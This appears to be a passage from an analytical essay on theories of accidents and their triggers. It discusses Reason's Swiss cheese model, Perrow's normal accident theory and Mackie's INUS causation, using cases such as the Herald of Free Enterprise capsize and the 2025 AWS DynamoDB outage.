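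An accident can also happen with no error at the front line. Hopkins gives the examples of *Challenger* and *Columbia*, the two space shuttles that NASA lost. Neither crew did anything unsafe, and he traces both losses to decisions that managers made before launch. There could still be a local trigger, and Reason counted the unusually cold night before *Challenger*'s launch as one. Hopkins's examples depend on treating the astronauts as the front line. Reason's definitions do not rule out putting the managers responsible for the launch there instead, in which case their decision could be called an active failure.

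### The Herald of Free Enterprise

Vehicles drove on and off the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* through large doors in its bow. On 6 March 1987 the ship left Zeebrugge in Belgium with these doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation, published that September, had confirmed 188 deaths.

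Sailing with the doors open was the active failure, or the result of several, since Reason describes a "bizarre combination" of them. One was that the crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep in his cabin.

Several latent conditions made such a lapse more likely. The ferry had too few crew for the work, and management pressed them hard to meet a strict timetable for docking at Dover. The bridge also had no light to show whether the bow doors were shut. This latent condition left a hole in the defences, because the captain could not see from the bridge that the doors were open.

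The unusual system state was the ship's nose-down position in the water, which brought the open doorway closer to the sea. Reason attributed this to an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities, and counted it as a local trigger. The high tide was particular to that day, but the berth never suited the ship, so the berth is better classed as a latent condition.

According to Reason, the Sheen inquiry concluded that the crew had inherited a defective system and were not the main instigators of the disaster. Their part was in effect "creating the conditions under which these latent failures could reveal themselves". This closely resembles Turner's view that the precipitating event reveals what has built up. But Turner would have expected some other event to reveal it sooner or later, whereas Reason was more open to the possibility that the right combination would never occur.

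The *Herald* case supports Reason's advice to look for weaknesses in the defences better than it supports his reason for giving it, that triggers are unforeseeable. Harbour authorities publish tide tables in advance, and leaving the bow doors open is an obvious hazard on a ferry. The exact combination was harder to foresee, but nobody needed to foresee it, because a warning light on the bridge would have helped regardless of the tide or which crew member was asleep.

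### The nuclear industry's figures

Most of Reason's evidence came from inquiries into famous disasters, but he also used some statistics. In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events that its members in the United States and elsewhere submitted in 1983 and 1984. It identified 387 root causes.

| Category | Share of root causes |
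|---|---|
| Human performance problems | 52% |
| Design deficiencies | 33% |
| Manufacturing deficiencies | 7% |
| External causes | 3% |
| Other or unknown | 5% |

INPO then divided the human performance problems into categories. Deficient procedures or documents accounted for 43% of them, lack of knowledge or training for 18%, failure to follow procedures for 16% and poor planning or scheduling for 10%. Miscommunication, supervision, policy and a few others made up the rest.

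Reason concluded that people had created at least 92% of the root causes (the sum of the first three rows), and that operators had initiated only about 8%. He attributed most of the others to maintenance or to decisions by managers and organisations.

He did not show how he got the 8%. It probably covers only the failures to follow procedures, since 16% of 52% is 8.3%. If so, it excludes operator mistakes that INPO attributed to poor training or miscommunication. Attributing everything in those two groups to operators would raise their share to about 21%, which is still a minority.

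The figures are weaker evidence about triggers than they seem. Eight per cent of 387 is about 31 root causes, so on Reason's estimate operators initiated at most about 31 of the 180 events. Something must have set off each of the others, perhaps usually a technical fault. But INPO's analysts were looking for *root* causes, so they may also have passed over the last error and recorded the poor procedure behind it, which would partly explain the low figure for operators.

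The figures also do not show how long each weakness had lain dormant, and dormancy is what makes a weakness latent. Like Turner's inquiry reports, they leave out the places where nothing went wrong. Most of these events were presumably much less serious than a disaster. The data support the modest claim that blaming operators misses most of what investigators find, but they do not show that latent conditions matter more than triggers.

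### Dominoes and Newton

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that Reason merely reinvented Heinrich's dominoes as slices of cheese. According to Hopkins, she says the model assumes a single root cause and a chain of failures, each leading to the next. She also says it overemphasises human error, neglects systemic factors and overlooks how people laid the foundations for an accident years before it happened.

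Hopkins rejects all five claims. The last is the easiest to dismiss, because a latent condition is one that can lie dormant for years. On the claim about a chain, he replies that the first domino's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas in Reason's model the failure of the first barrier does not cause the second to fail, and the second will normally hold. Each failure is therefore a necessary cause but not a sufficient one.

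This is right about the barriers but less convincing about the conditions further back. If the *Herald*'s doors had been shut, the sea would not have come through them. It is less certain that they would have been shut if the timetable had been looser. Time pressure makes mistakes more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely. Hopkins mentions this third kind of cause in a footnote and calls it statistical. Many of Reason's latent conditions seem to be causes of this kind, although Reason called every factor necessary.

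Leveson makes a better objection, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, that the model assumes independent barriers and some randomness in whether the holes line up. Hopkins accepts that barriers often depend on one another, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but says that this is not the fault of the model. Reason's text allows for this dependence, since one latent condition can weaken several defences, but most people use the picture of separate slices, which hides it.

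Dekker makes a more philosophical objection, that Reason's model, like Turner's, belongs to an outdated "Cartesian-Newtonian" view of the world. He takes Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, to imply that a large effect needs an equally large cause. He objects that disasters can grow out of small, banal events in normal work. Hopkins answers that the law implies nothing of the kind. A finger that pulls a trigger feels an equal force from the trigger, but this has no bearing on whether the bullet kills somebody. Reason would in any case have agreed that banal events can end in disaster.

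Dekker also argues that Newtonian thinking treats the future as predictable from the present. Real workplaces are not predictable, so he doubts the value of working backwards from an accident to its causes. Hopkins replies that investigators look for things that would have prevented the accident had they been different, which requires no prediction. But investigators also recommend changes, and a recommendation is a sort of prediction because it assumes the change will make future accidents less likely. Knowing that a light on the bridge would have saved the *Herald* is a good reason to expect lights to help other ferries, but it is not proof, since crews may come to rely on a light that fails.

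Dekker's third argument is that a sharp division between mind and matter leads investigators to settle for "human error" once they have ruled out a mechanical fault. This seems wrong about Reason, who spent much of his career asking why people make errors. Hopkins gives the example of someone who misreads a badly lit dial. An investigator using Reason's model would look at the lighting.

Hindsight can mislead people who are trying to prevent accidents, because it can make an ordinary timetable look significant once a ferry has capsized. Hopkins is too relaxed about this. He agrees that hindsight distorts judgements of blame, but calls it a virtue when the aim is prevention.

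Some of these critics have a stake in the debate. Leveson's theory of control failures and Dekker's theory of drift both compete with Reason's. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that accident models are also commercial products, and that Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting company with clients such as British Airways. Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour.

### Looking too far back

In his 1997 book, three years before the article that made the Swiss cheese model famous, Reason himself suspected that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place. Young, Shorrock and colleagues put it more strongly in 2004, in a passage quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, warning that an investigation using the model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was human error in the ordinary sense.

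The model gives investigators no rule for when to stop looking for latent conditions. Reason noticed early on that almost any investigation will find them if it goes deep enough, so finding them after an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. He later conceded that the model was "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", since no experiment could lead anyone to reject it. He added that he had never meant it to be a scientific model at that level and cared more about whether it was useful.

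The more remote causes are weak explanations even by that standard. Nearly every ferry company has a timetable and wants its captains to keep to it, so commercial pressure does little to explain why this ferry capsized and others did not. Safety managers would also find it hard to reduce that pressure. The missing light on the bridge was a latent condition too, but it was much closer to the accident, and the company could have fitted one.

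## Perrow: accidents built into complex, tightly coupled systems

Perrow was most interested in accidents that happen when parts of a system affect one another in dangerous ways that nobody knew about beforehand, so there is no remedy as obvious as a warning light on a ferry's bridge. He thought interactive complexity and tight coupling made a system prone to these accidents.

### Complexity and coupling

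Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Perrow contrasted complex interactions with linear ones, in which one step leads to the next in the expected order, or at least in plain view. For example, a crane dropping its load on a boiler is unplanned, but an operator who sees it happen knows what will follow.

The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, according to extracts from the 1999 edition of Perrow's book, posted as *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, heard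 explosions and withdrew, believing that the oil was still giving off explosive gas. The explosions came from three small gas tanks stored behind the door, which had burst in the heat.

The oil tank and the engine room were connected only by being close together. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia article on his theory, lists proximity among the sources of complexity, along with feedback loops, controls that do several jobs and instruments that measure things indirectly. Some complexity is there to save money. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but lets a fault in one stage disrupt the other.

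Tight coupling is a lack of slack or time between a system's parts, which lets a disturbance spread before anyone can step in. In such a system, processes cannot be delayed, the steps have a fixed order, and only one method will produce the result. Backups have to be designed in, because staff have little chance of improvising them.

Perrow put the two properties on a chart with four cells.

| | Mostly linear | More complex |
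|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A university has many unexpected interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent lecturer and reverse a bad decision next term. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and half-built cars can wait. Engineers can understand how a dam is failing, but they may be unable to stop one failure from causing the next. Of these four systems, only the nuclear plant has failures that are hard to understand and too little time to work them out.

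These are differences of degree, since most interactions are linear in every system, even a nuclear plant. A system's position on the chart can also change. Perrow thought air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft further apart in separate lanes.

### What "normal" means

A system accident, or normal accident, happens when several small failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. The warehouse fire was a component failure accident because its sequence was predictable. Even a long chain of failures is a component failure accident if it is predictable.

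Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the structure of the system makes them inevitable. The word has misled many people, although he wrote that it was "not a statement of frequency". He compared these accidents to death, which is normal even though each of us dies only once.

Bills and colleagues quote two of Perrow's estimates. Looking back on his research, he attributed "a substantial minority" of accidents in risky systems to unexpected interactions between small failures. He expected only a few disasters to be system accidents, and blamed the vast majority on organisations and, ultimately, on society and culture.

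Perrow's main example of a system accident was Three Mile Island. He excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in all of them. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) also excluded Fukushima, after the company that ran the plant admitted ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He wrote that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to play safe. In 1984 Perrow had expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl came two years later, but under his strict definition it did not count as evidence for his theory.

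Most system accidents are not catastrophes. After a gas leak from a chemical plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad if the wind, the warning given or the number of people nearby had been different. Perrow suspected that those in power kept building risky systems partly because it is hard for an accident to kill hundreds of people at once.

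### The argument for inevitability

Perrow's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Precautions make failures rarer but never eliminate them.
2. In a complex system, small failures can combine in more ways than anyone can list. Designers therefore cannot guard against every combination, and operators may not understand one when it happens.
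3. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread before anyone can work out what is wrong and stop them.
4. A system with both properties will therefore have an accident sooner or later, however hard people try to prevent it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and arithmetic supports the second. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million possible sets of three. An engineer who checked one set of three every second, around the clock, would need more than five years to check them all. Nearly all the sets would be harmless, but the engineer would not know in advance which ones.

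Perrow thought that even a good organisation would struggle to cope with surprises, because complexity and tight coupling make conflicting demands on it. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because the operators nearest to a strange fault have the best chance of understanding it. He doubted that an organisation could have both at once.

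The weak point in Perrow's argument is "sooner or later", which could mean decades or millennia. Suppose a country has 400 reactors, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a system accident in any year. The country should expect one accident every 25 years. If the chance is one in ten million, it should expect one every 25,000 years, long after the reactors have closed. Perrow's argument applies equally to both cases. It shows that the risk is not zero, but he needed evidence of its size to justify recommending that society abandon some technologies.

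### An ordinary fault as the trigger

Complexity and coupling are lasting conditions of a system, so even a normal accident needs an event to set it off. In Perrow's account, that event is an ordinary fault, such as a stuck valve or a blown fuse, which would be only a nuisance if other things didn't happen to be wrong at the same time.

*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) states this idea most clearly. Downer, a sociologist, points out that no complex system runs without trivial faults, and that engineers reasonably ignore them because the odds against a disastrous combination may be a billion to one. But a system with millions of parts has billions of possible combinations. Nobody knows how many of these are dangerous, but if a billion were, each with an independent one in a billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be about 63%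 (1 − 1/e).

Downer concludes that normal accidents are impossible to predict, even in principle, because nothing distinguishes the faults that will combine from the countless others that won't. Turner also thought the last error unimportant, but he believed that people had missed earlier events that contradicted their beliefs about safety. Perrow thought that many apparent warnings were ordinary faults that took on meaning only after an accident. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he noted that American nuclear companies were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. One of those reports might well describe a fault that would contribute to the next accident, but a reader would have no reason to pick it out.

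Downer's conclusion is too strong for a combination that has nearly caused an accident elsewhere, because people can identify it from the near miss. It is more convincing for combinations that have never occurred. Reason's advice to look for weaknesses is also less useful for these, because inspectors can fix the faults they find, but others will always remain, and inspectors cannot tell which repair prevented an accident.

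### How redundancy can add risk

The usual protection against ordinary faults is a spare. Suppose a pump fails once in every hundred times it is needed. Two independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as dirty fuel, both fail roughly once in a thousand times. Such common-cause failures make the second pump much less useful than it seems.

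Even so, two pumps in this example are about ten times safer than one. Redundancy makes things worse only if the extra equipment creates a new danger or changes how people behave. Both have happened. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where designers had added a piece of zirconium as a safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at the joint that failed. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first did not, but the first ring's failure led the second to fail too.

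Scott Sagan, a political scientist who extended Perrow's theory, applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. He argued that extra guards could reduce security through a shared error, because each guard left the work to the others, or because managers felt safe and took more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an effect is possible, but not how common it is at real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replies that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan accepts. More guards may still bring a substantial benefit.

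### The Amazon Web Services outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in its northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted until the next afternoon. Among other things, the outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains what went wrong. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many other Amazon services rely on. Their software finds it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into numerical addresses. The right addresses change as machines come and go, so AWS had automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced a new plan for directing traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor,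 put the plans into effect. The copies ran independently in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

An Enactor checked once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force, then updated a list of services one by one. That night one Enactor was unusually slow because it had to keep retrying some updates. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these to the whole list and then began a routine clean-up, deleting plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional entry and, because its initial check was now out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was the one in force, and with it every address in that entry. This left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan until engineers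 repaired it by hand.

The flaw was a race condition, which means that the result depends on which of two processes acts first. It lay dormant until the delay triggered it. AWS does not explain why the Enactor was slow. Retries were ordinary events that the designers had provided for, and presumably a great many had done no harm, so this is very close to Perrow's idea of a trigger. The redundancy also mattered, because the race needed a second Enactor to overtake the slow one.

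Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2.25 am, but other services still had problems. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through short leases that it must keep renewing. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing and went back into the queue, and the system stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4.14 am engineers began limiting the incoming work and restarting machines selectively, and by 5.28 am they had restored every lease.

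The next delay was in sending network settings to new servers. Another system put some of these servers into service before their settings had arrived, and they failed its health checks, sometimes even though nothing was wrong with them. The system therefore kept removing capacity and putting it back until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9.36 am. EC2 did not fully recover until 1.50 pm, more than eleven hours after the original fault was gone.

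#### Was it a system accident?

The deletion of the addresses fits Perrow's definition fairly well. A slow program, an out-of-date check and a routine clean-up combined in a way the designers had not foreseen, and each would have been harmless alone. The recovery fits too, because fixing one service helped overload another.

The spread to services that needed DynamoDB, by contrast, was a component failure accident in a tightly coupled system. The sequence was an expected one, since a program that needs a database fails when it cannot find it. AWS also had earlier experience of this. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 outage that affected other services in the same way, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that another failure in the region took many outside services offline four years before this one. The coupling had limits,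 however. Servers that were already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

A sceptic could call the first stage a component failure too. Race conditions are a familiar type of bug, and checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would probably have prevented this one. Perrow could answer that nearly every system accident looks easy to prevent once somebody has explained it, and that this was one of an unknown number of bugs. But he would need to say how easy an accident must be to prevent before it stops counting as normal, because his definition doesn't cover that.

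AWS's account also warrants some caution. AWS calls the interaction between the Enactors "unlikely", and Perrow warned in 1981 that owners prefer to describe an accident as a freak event or an isolated fault that they can fix, because neither description puts the whole system in question. AWS did take the fault seriously enough to switch off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections. Those protections will presumably make the system safer, but they also add parts that can interact.

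### Are the terms too vague to test?

AWS's engineers could describe every step of the outage, but it is still hard to say how complex or tightly coupled their system was. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls Perrow's concepts ill-defined and says that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. In the 1997 edition of *Man-made Disasters*, Pidgeon also found the two concepts hard to use in analysis and doubted that they were fully independent. For example, the lack of slack in the lease system's timing made the strange interaction possible, so the same feature could count as coupling or as complexity.

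Another problem is that Perrow may have placed some industries on his chart from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents, as he admitted in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. That would make it circular to use the chart to explain the accidents. He said the remedy was to test the scheme on systems he had not examined, using more rigorous concepts, and later researchers tried this on oil refineries.

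Leveson and colleagues also argue that the chart makes wrong predictions. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but rarely crash, while mining is lower down and has killed many people. This objection mostly fails, because the chart is about system accidents and miners generally die in component failure accidents. Their objection that Perrow treated every system in an industry as alike is stronger, because two nuclear plants can have quite different designs, and engineers can often choose how tightly to couple the parts.

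It is also unclear what could count against the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that an industry with no system accidents so far may still have one. When an accident does happen, a thorough investigation will usually find somebody who could have done better, which is grounds for not counting it as a system accident. Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, says the theory fails to explain any real accident. That seems too harsh, given the first stage of the AWS outage, but few accidents meet Perrow's strict definition. *Normal incidents*, an essay on software failures, accepts that other theories have superseded Perrow's and keeps only the idea that an incident can arise although everyone acted reasonably. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but it does not imply that such incidents are inevitable.

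### Organisations with excellent records

In the 1980s a group of researchers centred on the University of California at Berkeley began studying hazardous organisations that seemed to have very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They argued that the right training, culture and organisation could make dangerous work extremely safe. Sagan set their view against Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a comparison that Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces. Some of the main differences are these:

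| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Good design and management can do it | Impossible in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Safety as a goal | Comes first | Competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Makes up for unreliable parts | Often causes accidents |
| Learning from accidents | Trial and error can work, with help from simulations | Denial and faulty reporting get in the way |

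Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal and found a long series of close calls in formerly classified archives. The arsenal was a good test case because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. Borrie gives examples of what could go wrong. In 1961 a bomber dropped two nuclear bombs over North Carolina, and a single low-voltage switch stopped one of them from detonating. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused a false warning of a massive Soviet attack.

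Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. Leveson and colleagues are less sure, because the same near misses could show either how lucky the Americans were or how well their defences worked. The North Carolina bomb is easier to read as luck, since only one safeguard was left. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his verdict that the military had performed with "less success than we knew", but with more than anyone should reasonably have expected.

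The high-reliability researchers also had trouble saying which organisations they meant. Karlene Roberts, one of the group, proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation would pass. One that could fail at any second has 86,400 chances to fail each day, so it might have an accident every day and still qualify.

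They also dispute that the organisations in question were complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The researchers wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. If this is right, the good records do not refute Perrow, and they support his view that loose coupling is safer. The records also suggest that good management helps, but not that it would be enough in a system that its operators understand less well.

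### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues think that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that is never built is safe but produces nothing.

Their best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. Its landing legs unfolded during descent and produced a brief false signal, as expected. The software's engineers had been told that such a signal meant the probe had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the probe crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, so spare copies of them would not have prevented the crash.

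This is a problem for Perrow, because he defined accidents in terms of failures and no component had failed. He could reply that the design had failed, since he counted design among the things that can fail. But then almost any bad outcome would show that something had failed, and his first premise would be true by definition. It would be simpler to replace "failures" with "unexpected interactions", which were what he cared about.

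The distinction also weakens Perrow's case that accidents are inevitable. He argued that safety measures add complexity, but most of his examples were of redundancy. Leveson and colleagues reply that engineers have other methods, some of which make a system simpler. They can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. They also don't always need to foresee how an accident will start. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without listing all the ways the ship might sink.

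Perrow accepted much of this. He recommended building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the rest. In his encyclopedia article, he called the turn of the year 2000 "very reassuring" because many computers had mishandled the date but their failures had stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. His disagreement with the engineers was largely about whether companies would pay for looser designs, which are often less efficient. He would still have shut down any system that could not be made safe enough this way. He also suggested a smaller change for nuclear plants, to stop putting the storage pools for spent fuel on top of them, since he saw no engineering need for it.

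## What counts as a trigger, and how often triggers meet dormant flaws

Turner, Reason and Perrow all thought that something has to set a disaster off, but they had different kinds of things in mind. In the warehouse, the shut valve, the faulty charger and the stacked cardboard were all but-for causes of the loss, as Hopkins uses the term, but most people would call only the charger fire the trigger. Philosophers and lawyers have written much about how people single out one cause in this way.

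### Necessary and sufficient causes

Necessity and sufficiency are logical relations, so one thing can be necessary or sufficient for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Penelope, who remembers giving a lecture. Her memory is sufficient for us to infer that she gave the lecture, but it did not cause the lecture.

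In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the Australian philosopher Mackie considered what experts mean when they conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. He thought they mean that it was part of a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, and that the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because it would have done no harm with nothing flammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. It was not necessary either, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

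Let P be the fire, A the short circuit, X the other conditions in its set, and Y all the other sets that would have been enough. P happens if and only if (A and X) or Y. A is an INUS condition if neither A nor X is enough alone. Saying that A caused P on a particular night roughly adds that A and X were present that night and Y was not.

Let P be the loss of the warehouse and A the charger fire, so that X includes the shut valve. Y includes many sets in which the valve is still shut but something else, such as the wiring, starts the fire. The shut valve therefore belongs to many of the sufficient sets and the charger to only a few. This makes Turner's claim that the last error hardly matters fairly exact, since most of the ways to lose the building would remain if the charger had been sound. But the result depends on how we describe the trigger. If we call it "a fire" rather than "a charger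 fire", it belongs to all of the sets, because a warehouse cannot burn down without a fire.

Reason called each factor in an accident necessary but insufficient on its own, and Cook wrote much the same in *How Complex Systems Fail* about small failures in hospitals and elsewhere. Strictly, each factor is necessary only to the particular combination of factors that occurred.

Sometimes a trigger does not even pass the but-for test. Mackie discusses a barn full of straw that lightning strikes at the same moment as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into it. Either one alone would have burned the barn, so neither passes the test. Mackie thought that people are unsure what to call a cause in such cases. These cases matter for accident inquiries because flaws can double up in the same way. If the warehouse's sprinkler pump had been broken as well as its valve shut, fixing only one of them would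 not have saved the building. An investigator who applied the but-for test to one flaw at a time would rule out both as causes.

### Causes and background conditions

Under the INUS formula, the charger, the valve and the oxygen in the air all have the same status. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré asked why people call some such factors causes and others mere conditions. Their answer, set out in Lipton (1992), *Causation Outside the Law*, and Summers (2018), *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, is that people pick out either a voluntary human act or something abnormal as the cause. When an arsonist burns down a house, people blame the arsonist and leave out the oxygen. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory that takes special precautions to exclude oxygen, they might well say that oxygen caused it.

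A cause in this sense doesn't have to be an event. Hart and Honoré also counted an icy road and a failure to wrap up in cold weather as causes.

They recognised that what counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. Suppose a man with an ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because he always has the ulcer, while his doctor blames the ulcer, because most people can eat parsnips. Lipton objects that the parsnips would still explain the indigestion if the man ate them at every meal, so abnormality cannot be the only basis for choosing a cause.

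Mackie calls the range of cases a person is comparing a causal field. A cause distinguishes the cases in the field that have the result from those that don't, so something present in every case can't be a cause. The wife is presumably comparing this evening with other evenings, and the doctor this man with other people. Similarly, the charger distinguishes the night of the warehouse fire from other nights, and the valve distinguishes this warehouse from others that have had charger fires.

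"Trigger" usually means the factor that came late or was unusual, so it depends partly on what the speaker regards as normal. Suppose small fires break out in a warehouse every week and the sprinklers always put them out. A contractor shuts the sprinkler valve on Monday, and on Thursday a fire destroys the building. Many people would say that shutting the valve set off the disaster, even though the fire came later, because fires were routine there.

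Hart and Honoré added that what is normal is often a matter of habit or convention. A missed valve check therefore stands out as a cause at a company that checks its valves every week, but is part of the background at one that has never checked them. This makes the worse company's failure harder for accident investigators to see.

Psychologists have found some support for the two principles. Summers reviewed the experiments and concluded that both are well founded, contrary to critics such as the legal scholar Jane Stapleton. She called judges' appeals to common sense about causes "an empty slogan". *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes growing evidence that people name the abnormal factor when an outcome needs several factors together, and the normal one when any one of them would have been enough. Accidents in well-defended systems usually need several factors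 together.

Suddenness may also affect what counts as a trigger. In *Causal and Counterfactual Reasoning about Gradual and Abrupt Events*, Cheung, Leone and colleagues (2025) gave 109 people short stories in which a gradual and an abrupt event both contributed to an outcome. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each event had caused it. For bad environmental outcomes, the abrupt event averaged 5.45 and the gradual one 4.53. Bad financial outcomes showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The gradual event scored higher in stories about physical health, and there was no significant difference in those about mental health.

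The abrupt event always came later in these stories, and a further experiment suggested that closeness in time might explain the preference for it. If accident investigators judge as these participants did, they will tend to overrate the trigger of an oil spill. But they probably do better than members of the public reading a paragraph, and the health results show that people can give slow causes their due. (Reason may have chosen a good metaphor when he compared latent failures to germs.)

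Lipton also gives a reason to leave out some but-for causes. Suppose a driver speeds, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. Still, nobody would blame the earlier speeding, because it did not make a collision more likely. Any delay in the Hixon transporter's journey that morning was a cause of this sort. A useful account of flaws and triggers should include only things that raise the chance of an accident.

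### Kinds of trigger

Triggers fall roughly into five kinds.

- A demand on a defence that has already failed, such as a fire beneath sprinklers that have no water.
- A change in operating conditions. Reason gives the example of Chernobyl, where operators tested a voltage generator just before the reactor's annual shutdown, under a plan that required them to switch off the emergency cooling.
- The removal of something that hid the flaw. Suppose a hospital's drug pump delivers slightly too much, and an experienced nurse always corrects for it. When she retires, her replacement trusts the display. Cook, who was a doctor, thought that complex systems contain many flaws at any time and keep working partly because people make them work.
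- Growth in use. A shop's software that numbers its orders with five digits will work until order 100,000.
- A second fault. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule issued by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a pair of failures in the thrust reverser system caused the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004. A thrust reverser slows an aircraft after landing and is very dangerous if it opens in flight.

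The kinds overlap. The warehouse fire was a demand on the sprinklers, but it began with a fault in the charger.

Even so, some triggers on the list can be anticipated, although Reason claims that it is virtually impossible to foresee all of them. Changes in operating conditions, staff departures and growth often follow from decisions made in advance. The Chernobyl test, for example, had a written plan. A manager who knows that such a change is coming can look for flaws beforehand, even without knowing which one it would expose. Fires and second faults usually come without notice, but engineers can often estimate how frequently they happen.

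### What the three theories say about triggers

| | Turner | Reason | Perrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of the trigger | A precipitating event that ends the incubation period and reveals what has built up | A local trigger: an active failure, technical fault or unusual system state that combines with latent conditions | An ordinary fault that interacts with other small failures |
| Can people foresee it? | Only a few dissidents can | Some triggers, but not all | They can expect the fault, but not the combination |
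| Importance | Low, because another event would have done the same | Necessary, but a poorer target for prevention than latent conditions | Low, because the system's structure makes an accident inevitable |

Turner, Perrow and Reason disagree partly because they compared different cases. Turner wanted to know why disasters happen in places that people think are safe. Small errors happen in all such places, so they cannot explain why only some had disasters. Perrow compared kinds of technology, and valves stick in all of them, so a stuck valve does not distinguish them either. Reason needed the trigger to explain why a system that had carried latent failures for years had an accident on a particular day. When he turned to prevention, he cared more about how organisations differed, and the trigger became less important.

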